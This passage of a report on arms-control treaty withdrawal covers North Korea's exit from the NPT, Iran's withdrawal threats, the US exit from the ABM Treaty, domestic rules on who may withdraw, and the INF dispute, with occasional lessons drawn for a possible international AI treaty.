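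The inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to examine other sites near the declared ones. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's governing board backed the inspectors. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited the inspectors' alleged bias and "Team Spirit", a military exercise that the United States and South Korea had resumed. Although the treaty still bound North Korea during the notice period, the country did not offer to let inspectors in.

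The United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement questioning whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider and to admit the inspectors. China would not support a stronger resolution.

On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal was to take effect, North Korea said in a joint statement with the United States that it had "decided unilaterally to suspend" the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. According to *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021), it then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and denied that it had to let inspectors do their work.

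The dispute nearly led to war. In June 1994, while President Bill Clinton and his advisers were discussing the use of force, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, would negotiate. Clinton held back, and in October the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework, which restrained North Korea's plutonium production. North Korea had therefore gained direct talks with the United States through its 1993 notice of withdrawal, while the other parties had gained a delay of several years but not full inspections. North Korea later appeared to have been secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb.

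### The announcement of 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down in 2002. In January President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". In October an American envoy, James Kelly, visited Pyongyang, and the United States announced afterwards that North Korea had confirmed that it had a hidden weapons programme. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea lifted the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It held that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. It repeated its earlier complaints about military exercises and inspectors, and added new ones about the "axis of evil" speech and threats of a blockade and a pre-emptive attack. Although no one had attacked it, North Korea called the withdrawal an act of self-defence.

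In April the Security Council expressed concern. China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. The talks that followed included China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the United States, but did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

*Withdrawal from arms control treaties* (Ahlström, 2004) describes North Korea's withdrawal as the first use of an extraordinary-events clause to leave a modern multilateral arms-control agreement. The United States had used a similar clause a few months earlier to leave the two-party Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ahlström found neither government's reasons persuasive and concluded that the duty to explain had not restrained either of them. He also noted that neither had suffered for leaving, which might encourage others to do the same.

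The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later it unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to take binding measures against threats to peace. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. It also banned the supply of heavy weapons, luxury goods and materials for nuclear and missile programmes, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes. After a second test in May 2009, the Council repeated the demand and tightened the sanctions in Resolution 1874.

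North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the first of these sanctions came forty-five months later. A nuclear test prompted the Security Council to act, and by then sanctions could punish North Korea but were too late to prevent it from becoming a nuclear power.

### Who judges the extraordinary events

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that Article X lets a state leave only if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. In their view, North Korea's 1993 notice failed this test. The joint exercises in South Korea were routine and did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. They also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the spread of nuclear weapons. This is doubtful, because the treaty depends on inspection. Even so, a quarrel with inspectors hardly endangers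 a country's supreme interests.

Evans reads the article differently because it gives each state a "right" to withdraw if that state "decides" that the events exist, and it sets up no body to review the decision. In this reading, the only limit is the general duty of good faith. The US government has taken much the same view. In 2005 it called withdrawal a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with its position when negotiating the treaty. In 2007 it added that the treaty gives no one the power to stop a withdrawal, even if the reasons are "frivolous or improper".

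State practice mostly supports Evans. The joint statement of 1993 questioned North Korea's reasons for leaving. The Security Council deplored the decision in its resolutions, but it has never ruled on whether those reasons were legally sufficient.

The Security Council can act without ruling on a state's reasons for withdrawing, because its power comes from the UN Charter and it has to decide only whether the withdrawal threatens international peace. Whether the state faces sanctions therefore need not depend on how good its reasons are. Action requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so one permanent member can protect a departing state, as happened with North Korea in 1993 and 2003.

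### Was the exit of 2003 valid?

Article X has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. If North Korea's statement of June 1993 amounted to revoking its notice, which the Vienna Convention allows, then its announcement of January 2003 was a new notice and could not take effect before 10 April. If the 1993 notice was only suspended, one day of the notice period remained. But then North Korea had to justify its exit with the reasons in that notice, which did not include the "axis of evil" or the threat of a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that a military exercise held in 1993 was a poor reason for leaving ten years later.

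Letting a state suspend its notice would also, in practice, remove the protection that the notice period gives other members. Any member could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and from then on leave at a day's warning whenever it liked.

The short notice does not necessarily mean that North Korea is still a party. Evans cites two international lawyers, Asada and Kirgis, who treat the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. On their view, a state that gives too little notice breaks its promise and may owe reparation, but it still leaves. Helfer, by contrast, holds that a state which ignores a treaty's exit terms generally remains a party. Even so, the short notice probably no longer matters. As Bunn and Timerbaev concede, more than three months have passed since January 2003, so the announcement could count as a new notice that took effect in April. It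 is still disputed whether North Korea ever sent all the other parties a proper statement of its reasons.

Governments have avoided settling whether North Korea has left the treaty. In 2005 G8 leaders urged it to return to full compliance with the treaty, which implied that it still belonged. In 2009 the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty "at an early date". Evans takes the demand to return as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea among the 191 parties but describes its withdrawal as "legally contested".

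Because it is unclear whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty, the other members do not have to accept its exit or explain what they will do about a member with nuclear weapons. This ambiguity has had little legal effect since 2006, because the Security Council's binding resolutions apply to North Korea whether or not it is a party. Even if its exit was valid, North Korea remains liable under the Vienna Convention for its earlier violations.

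### Leaving with a member's technology

Members may export nuclear materials and equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards apply to them. But the standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A government could import a reactor or build an enrichment plant under inspection, give three months' notice of withdrawal, and then claim that the inspectors no longer had the right to be there.

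A state could come close to building a bomb before giving notice of withdrawal. The treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, and Evans argues that this covers little more than building the device or its key components. During the negotiations, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to ban "preparing to manufacture" as well. On Evans's reading, some early research and design work is lawful, as is enriching uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards. Other lawyers read the ban more broadly, and on either reading a state that hides nuclear material from inspectors violates its safeguards agreement.

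Bunn and Timerbaev argue that a departing state should not be free to turn its civilian facilities to military use, because it acquired them while promising, by joining the treaty, to use them only for peaceful purposes. They also argue that safeguards should stay in place after the state leaves, since suppliers could export to it only under safeguards. This is a fair argument from the treaty's purpose, but Article X contains no survival clause to support it.

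A duty to return imported goods would have had little effect on North Korea. Its Soviet reactor arrived some twenty years before the country joined the treaty, it built its plutonium plant itself, and it could not have returned its engineers' knowledge. An AI treaty that gave members access to advanced chips or models in exchange for restraint would face the same problem, and its negotiators would have to decide in advance what a departing state could keep.

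### Proposals to tighten Article X

North Korea's exit led to a series of proposals, most of them for the treaty's 2005 review conference. These conferences take place about every five years and normally decide by consensus. The UN Secretary-General had also appointed a panel of senior figures to report on threats to international security.

| Proposal | Supporters in 2004 and 2005 | Main obstacle |
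|---|---|---|
| A prompt Security Council meeting after any notice | United States | One permanent member can veto any action |
| Immediate checks on whether the departing state has complied | UN panel | Inspectors need access, which North Korea refused |
| Liability for violations committed before leaving | UN panel, European Union, Japan, United States | No court can hear the case without the state's consent |
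| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear facilities after exit | European Union | The standard agreement ends with membership |
| Freezing, dismantling or returning imported equipment | European Union, Japan | Home-built plants and knowledge are unaffected |

The conference adopted none of these because it failed to agree on any substantive conclusions. Bunn and Timerbaev suggested that the Security Council and the IAEA issue their own statements on what would follow a withdrawal.

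The Council did so in September 2009, in Resolution 1887. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events that the departing state cited, and affirmed that a state stays responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged exporters to sell nuclear material and equipment only on the condition that they could demand its return if the buyer left the treaty or broke its safeguards agreement. It urged them to require that safeguards on such goods continue.

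Writing these conditions into export contracts avoids having to amend the treaty. An amendment would need the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, and would bind only the states that ratified it. A buyer that has agreed to the conditions also cannot easily complain that they take away its right to leave the treaty. But the conditions are hard to enforce, because a government determined to build a bomb is unlikely to return its reactor.

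Some governments object to any restriction on the right to withdraw. Russia told the 2005 conference that it favoured political measures to make states more responsible when they decide to leave, but opposed revising the treaty's provisions.

Making withdrawal harder would also alter the treaty's original bargain. The withdrawal clause was partly a concession to countries that were giving up nuclear weapons while others kept them, and several of those countries regarded the right to leave as a remedy if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. A stricter Article X would limit that right without adding to the nuclear powers' obligations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, raised the underlying grievance in May 2026, when she said that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to expect others to honour their obligations if they neglected their own.

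Another objection, which Evans considers, is that the Security Council exceeds its powers if it orders a state back into a treaty that the state left under the treaty's own terms. He finds the order to North Korea defensible because North Korea's secret weapons programme was a threat to peace. A state that left with a clean inspection record would have a better case against such an order.

### Iran's threats and the 2026 review conference

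Iran has threatened for years to leave the treaty but has not given notice. It raised the possibility after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, and in January 2020 it said it might leave if the deal's remaining parties referred its programme to the Security Council. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry said during that war that parliament was preparing a withdrawal bill, but parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Some members of parliament threatened withdrawal again later that summer, when Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions.

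A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. The treaty's review conference opened in New York two months later and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. It therefore made no decision on withdrawal, and the next conference is not until 2031.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) reports that the American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage and suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance.

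The negotiators had already removed every reference to North Korea from the draft. Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount that Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep a call for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Russia, with Iran's support, replied that "this issue is closed". In 1993 Russia had joined the United States and Britain in questioning North Korea's right to leave the treaty.

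Iran discussed withdrawal again in the autumn, after the deadline for a final peace agreement with the United States had passed. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying in September that Iran had not decided and still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons. The next day, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for a bill to leave the treaty. By 1 November, Rezaei had warned that Iran could withdraw if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

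Iran had still not given notice of withdrawal in late November. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reported that on the 23rd its foreign ministry said Iran remained a party and had made no decision. The same day, the head of parliament's national security committee said that members would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

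If Iran gave notice, it could offer much better reasons than North Korea had. Evans argued in 2021 that Iran's grounds were already more defensible, because the United States had killed one of its leading generals, Qassem Soleimani, whereas nobody had attacked North Korea. The bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards is a stronger ground. It is extraordinary, concerns the treaty's subject and plainly affects Iran's security, so it would probably meet even the stricter test that Bunn and Timerbaev apply. But Iran would remain answerable for the breaches of its safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board has found.

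The main deterrent to withdrawal may be the danger of giving notice. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports the view of Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the same parliamentary committee, that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because even announcing or debating an exit could bring further harm. Iran's enemies have already bombed it twice, and three months' notice would give them time to attack again. A government that reasons this way will stay in the treaty while it decides whether to build a bomb. If it decides to build one, it has strong reason to do so in secret and give notice afterwards.

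## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and who decides on withdrawal

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, seven months before North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two treaties had very similar exit clauses. The United States gave the full six months' notice and did not accuse Russia of any violation. President George W. Bush made the decision without asking Congress, and American lawyers still disagree about how much power a president has to do so.

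### What the treaty limited

In 1972 each superpower relied on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would need more missiles to keep that ability, and both would spend heavily on attack and defence. The treaty therefore banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could keep two sites, one around its capital and one at a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

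The treaty also restricted weapons that nobody had yet deployed. Under Article V, neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, these bans were meant to ease "the pressures of technological change". If new kinds of defence based on "other physical principles" appeared, the parties were to discuss how to limit them. A joint commission handled compliance questions, and the parties reviewed the treaty every five years.

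This makes the treaty one of the closest precedents for an agreement on advanced AI, which would also have to restrict systems that do not yet exist. Compliance was easier to check in 1972, because each side could use its own satellites to watch the other's missile tests and large radars, whereas satellite images can reveal a data centre but cannot show what model is being trained inside it.

The first serious challenge to the treaty came from a new interpretation of its text. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed using lasers and other weapons in space to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. *Is that Legal?* (Penney, 2002) recounts how the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, then concluded that the treaty allowed the testing of space-based technologies that had not been available in 1972. The administration adopted this reading in October 1985, although every earlier administration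 had read the treaty more strictly. Congress, the Soviet Union and America's NATO allies objected. Limits on future technology are especially open to reinterpretation because drafters cannot describe exactly what they are banning.

### The case for leaving

By the late 1990s, American politicians worried less about Russia than about a small missile attack by a state such as North Korea or Iraq. In 1999 Congress voted overwhelmingly to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Bill Clinton planned a single site in Alaska with 100 interceptors. The treaty allowed that number, but not in Alaska and not to defend the whole country. Clinton asked Russia for amendments that would move the permitted site and relax the rules on radars and satellite sensors, but Russia refused.

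Bush wanted a larger system with several layers, which might include interceptors at sea and in space. Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* describes the administration's argument that some hostile governments might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation, and that others might use a few missiles to frighten the United States out of defending an ally. Officials also hoped that a working defence would discourage countries from acquiring missiles at all. They complained that the treaty stopped them from testing promising technologies and was based on a hostility between Washington and Moscow that had ended.

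In June 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, warned NATO allies that American tests would soon reach the treaty's limits. In October he reportedly postponed three tests that would have violated the treaty.

It was unclear whether the defences would work. An internal Pentagon report of August 2000 found the technology too immature for anyone to judge its effectiveness or predict when it would be ready. Two interception tests failed that year. Two succeeded in 2001, the second of them ten days before Bush announced the withdrawal, but the target warheads carried a beacon that helped guide the interceptors to them. The United States withdrew partly to find out what a more ambitious defence could do. Members of any treaty that bans testing cannot be sure how much they are giving up by complying.

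Many Democrats in Congress opposed leaving the treaty. On 10 September 2001, Senator Joe Biden warned that an American missile defence would lead China to expand its nuclear arsenal, which would push India and then Pakistan to respond. Senate Democrats had also drafted a measure requiring Congress to approve any test that would violate the treaty. They dropped it after the terrorist attacks of 11 September to show unity on national security.

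### The notice and the six months that followed

Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The United States sent notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the former Soviet republics that had agreed in 1997 to take the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. That agreement had never entered into force, so notifying all four let the United States avoid an argument about who its treaty partner was.

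The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the withdrawal notice. The extraordinary events cited in the notice were that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were ready to use such weapons against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The notice also called U.S. relations with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial".

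The United States' reasons for withdrawing fitted the exit clause better than North Korea's complaints about military exercises, because the spread of missiles was plainly related to the treaty's subject. But missiles had been spreading gradually for years, so it is odd to call their spread an extraordinary event. The attackers of 11 September had used airliners, and Russian officials had already pointed out that a missile shield would not have stopped them. Russia nevertheless accepted that the United States had a right to leave.

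The treaty stayed in force during the notice period, and relations did not break down. On 24 May 2002 Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed a new treaty that would limit each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June. Builders began work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days, but the first interceptor was not in place until July 2004. Russia therefore had more than two and a half years between the notice and the first interceptor, mostly because construction was slow. Parties to a treaty on a faster-moving technology could not count on such a long delay.

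### Did the withdrawal do much harm?

The early evidence suggested that it did not. On the day of the announcement, Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. Both countries went on reducing their deployed nuclear forces and agreed on still lower limits in 2010. The American defence also stayed small, with 44 long-range interceptors at the end of 2017, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site.

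One immediate loss was START II, a 1993 agreement between the United States and Russia that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. When the Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, the approval law listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the events that would entitle Russia to withdraw (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The agreement had never entered into force, so the two countries lost only a limit they had hoped for.

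The main evidence of harm came much later, in March 2018, when Putin presented new nuclear weapons including a heavy missile called Sarmat, a gliding warhead called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed. Sarmat is designed to carry several warheads, which START II would have prohibited.

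A leader announcing new weapons has an obvious reason to blame his rival for them. Soviet engineers had also begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's plans, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway.

Putin's calm in 2001 is also poor evidence that the withdrawal was harmless. Russia was short of money, and Kile reports that Russian officials and analysts feared that American defences would keep growing while their own nuclear forces shrank. A government in that position has good reason to play down a change it can't afford to answer. Military planners also have to prepare for what a rival may build over several decades, and after 2002 no treaty limited American missile defences. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger system that would include interceptors in space, which Article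 V had banned.

Biden's prediction about China has come partly true. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, several times as many as in 2001. But most of the increase came long after the American withdrawal, and China's wider rivalry with the United States gave it other reasons to expand its arsenal.

The withdrawal probably strengthened the case in Moscow for weapons that can evade missile defences, though it is hard to say which of them Russia would not have developed otherwise. Anyone assessing the withdrawal in 2003 would have missed nearly all of this.

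### Who can take the United States out of a treaty?

*Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) explains that, under international law, a withdrawal notice from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister is normally valid even if sending it broke the country's own constitution. Any restraint on these officials has to come from domestic law.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how withdrawal practice has changed. For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress shared the decision. Congress often authorized or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents regularly complied. In 1899 President William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority.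 Unilateral withdrawals became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were normal by the end of the twentieth century.

Supporters of a role for Congress argue that the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", like statutes, and that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Supporters of presidential power reply that treaties and statutes are made differently, since Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto but the Senate cannot force a president to ratify a treaty. They also compare withdrawal to dismissing a senior official, which a president can often do alone even though the appointment required the Senate's consent.

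The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question in 1979. President Jimmy Carter had given a year's notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of his recognition of the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of Congress. An appeals court reversed the ruling, reasoning in part that requiring Senate consent could trap the country in a treaty that the president and almost two-thirds of the senators wanted to leave.

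In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in December 1979, shortly before the treaty was due to end, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the president and Congress to settle, not the courts. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed with them but thought the case premature, because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its consent but never held a final vote. Powell added that if Congress formally challenged a president, the Court would have a duty to decide. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, and he relied on the president's power to recognize foreign governments, which most treaty withdrawals do not involve.

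The Justice Department read this inconclusive case broadly. A month before Bush gave notice, Yoo and Delahunty (2001), in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, advised the White House that a president could end a treaty alone and that courts would not review the decision. They also concluded that he could suspend parts of the ABM Treaty to allow missile tests, even if doing so violated international law. On that view, American law would not have required Bush to wait out the six months. He did wait, but a treaty partner reading the opinion would have had little reason to rely on the notice period.

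Opponents in Congress acted late. On 6 June 2002 Representative Dennis Kucinich tried to bring to the floor a resolution calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The House blocked it by 254 votes to 169. Five days later, and two days before the treaty ended, Kucinich and 31 other members sued. Judge Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December. He held that the members could not sue because they had suffered no personal injury, since any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole, and that the dispute was a political question. The Arms Control Association (2003) reported that the members decided not to appeal.

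### The Open Skies withdrawal of 2020

Both *Goldwater* and the Kucinich case left open what would happen if Congress passed a law to restrict withdrawal. Congress passed such a law in 2019 for the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty had 34 parties, including Russia, and required six months' notice but no particular grounds for leaving. The law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before sending a notice of withdrawal. Trump signed it but reserved the right to disregard the waiting period.

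On 22 May 2020 the administration told Congress that it was leaving and sent the notice without waiting. It accused Russia of years of violations, such as restricting flights over Kaliningrad and refusing one over a military exercise. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, defended the decision in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional because only the president can carry out a treaty's exit clause. The chairmen of two House committees called the withdrawal a "direct violation" of the law in a letter described by the American Society of International Law.

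The 120 days mattered because of the election that November. If the administration had waited, it could not have sent the notice before 19 September, and the withdrawal would have taken effect around 19 March 2021. Joe Biden became president on 20 January and could have revoked the notice before then. Instead, the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, while Trump was still in office.

Biden had opposed the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) warned that rejoining could be complex and slow. In May 2021 his administration told Russia it would not return, and Russia left that December. Rejoining would probably have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, even though a president had withdrawn the country alone in six months.

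According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2020 opinion appears to be the first public claim that Congress could not restrict the president's power to leave a treaty even by passing a law. Earlier administrations had argued only that a president could leave a treaty if Congress was silent.

In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO's founding treaty without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first American statute to forbid a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. Courts may be more willing to hear a case under it than they were in 1979, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges could decide whether a law unconstitutionally limits the president's foreign-policy powers. A plaintiff would still need standing to sue, which the court found Kucinich lacked.

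Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, argues that the Court should hear such a case and reject the claim of exclusive presidential power. The argument relies on the principle that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The long history of shared decisions between presidents and Congress makes this a strong argument, but no court has yet applied it to a treaty withdrawal.

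### Courts and parliaments in other countries

Most constitutions have no rule on leaving treaties. Helfer cites a count of 190 written constitutions in which 43 address the subject, and all but four of those require the legislature to approve withdrawal from at least some treaties. About a dozen countries have rules in statutes or regulations. In most other countries the executive has decided alone, even in some democracies where the legislature must approve joining a treaty.

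Courts have intervened twice in recent years. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Prime Minister Theresa May planned to give notice of withdrawal without a vote in Parliament. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that she needed Parliament's approval, because leaving would remove rights that people held under British law. Parliament agreed, and May gave notice on 29 March. The case delayed the notice by a few months at most. The ruling may not protect arms-control treaties, because they seldom give rights to individuals.

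In February 2017, South Africa's High Court ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally by sending its October 2016 notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court without Parliament's approval. The government revoked the notice as a result.

If the government had ignored the ruling, South Africa would have ceased to be a party under international law in October 2017, while its own statute on cooperation with the Court remained in force. Venezuela's 2013 withdrawal from the American Convention on Human Rights created a similar conflict. Helfer lists it as contrary to Venezuela's constitution but valid internationally.

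South Africa had to give a year's notice, so its court could rule before the withdrawal took effect. The ruling came after four months, by which time the three-month notice period common in weapons treaties would have run out.

### Does a domestic brake make a promise more credible abroad?

If a president can withdraw from a treaty without the legislature's consent, the country's treaty partners have to trust every future president. If the legislature must also agree, a single election is less likely to end the treaty, and the debate gives other governments early warning. The Open Skies case shows how much such checks could matter, because a waiting period of only four months would have left the decision to a president who wanted to stay in the treaty.

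The same case shows why a foreign government should be cautious about relying on such a law. Trump ignored the law, no court stopped him, and the withdrawal was valid under international law. His failure to wait 120 days would not have given Russia grounds to insist that the United States was still a member.

A legislature may also want to leave a treaty. Congress had called for a national missile defence before Bush took office, and the House refused to consider Kucinich's resolution. Bush might well have won a vote on withdrawal in the months after 11 September. Requiring legislative consent protects a treaty best when a president has little support for leaving. It gives the least protection in a national emergency of the kind that exit clauses in arms control are written for.

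Domestic restraints on withdrawal also differ greatly between rivals. In an authoritarian state, the executive is likely to make the decision regardless of what the constitution says. An American law requiring a vote of Congress might reassure China about the United States, but a similar rule in China would do little to reassure Americans. Senators might then object that only the United States was limiting its own freedom to withdraw.

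Ordinary legislation may preserve a treaty's limits better than a rule about who can give notice of withdrawal. A president who withdraws from a treaty usually cannot repeal the statute that implemented it. If Congress had implemented an AI treaty by requiring licences for large training runs, companies would still need them after the withdrawal until Congress changed the law. Such a law would do less to restrain the government's own projects, particularly secret military ones.

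Negotiators could also write into the treaty that a notice of withdrawal is valid only if it comes with proof of the legislature's approval. A notice without that proof would be invalid under international law as well as domestic law, and the other parties could object to it. A one-party state could easily meet this condition, so the clause would mostly slow down democracies.

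## The INF Treaty and New START: breach, suspension and expiry

A treaty can stop working before anyone withdraws from it. One party may break it in secret, suspend the duties it dislikes, or wait for it to expire. The last two treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons broke down in these ways. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of cheating. Inspections under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, stopped in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

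### The missile dispute

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*.

The United States accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729. The treaty let a party test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this rule to disguise the 9M729, testing it first from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher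 to less than 500. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI treaty that limited individual training runs could have the same weakness if developers found ways to combine the results of several permitted runs.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia denied any violation and did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then maintained that the missile was an upgrade of a permitted one and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range.

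Russia also accused the United States of violations, citing the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests, armed drones, and the Mk-41 launchers at missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. According to the American Society of International Law, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the drone violations began in 1999. The United States replied that the charges were false and that it had answered them in detail, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019).

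The complaint about launchers had some basis. American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk-41 launcher, and launching a Tomahawk from land would have violated the treaty. The United States answered that the sites in Europe lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks.

The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. The White House later counted more than 30 meetings with Russia over nearly six years. The commission had no neutral members and no power to decide who was right, so each side could repeat its position indefinitely.

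At a final meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the banned range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge, argued that inspecting the missile would not reveal how far it could fly. She was probably right, but her position left Russia no way to prove its compliance while keeping the missile.

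### Why the United States suspended the treaty and gave notice on the same day

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which had never joined and was building missiles of the same range. *What's Happening with the INF Treaty?* (Anderson, 2018) cites media reports that the administration had planned to announce an immediate exit until European allies persuaded it to move more slowly.

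On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared that Russia was in "material breach" of the INF Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. Until then, the administration had accused Russia only of a "violation". Opinio Juris' *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?* (2014) had pointed out that the United States was not calling the violation "material". The weaker term let the United States protest without claiming a right to suspend or end the treaty. Congress was more willing to use the stronger term, and in a defence law passed in 2018 it gave its opinion that the breach was material and that the United States could lawfully suspend the treaty.

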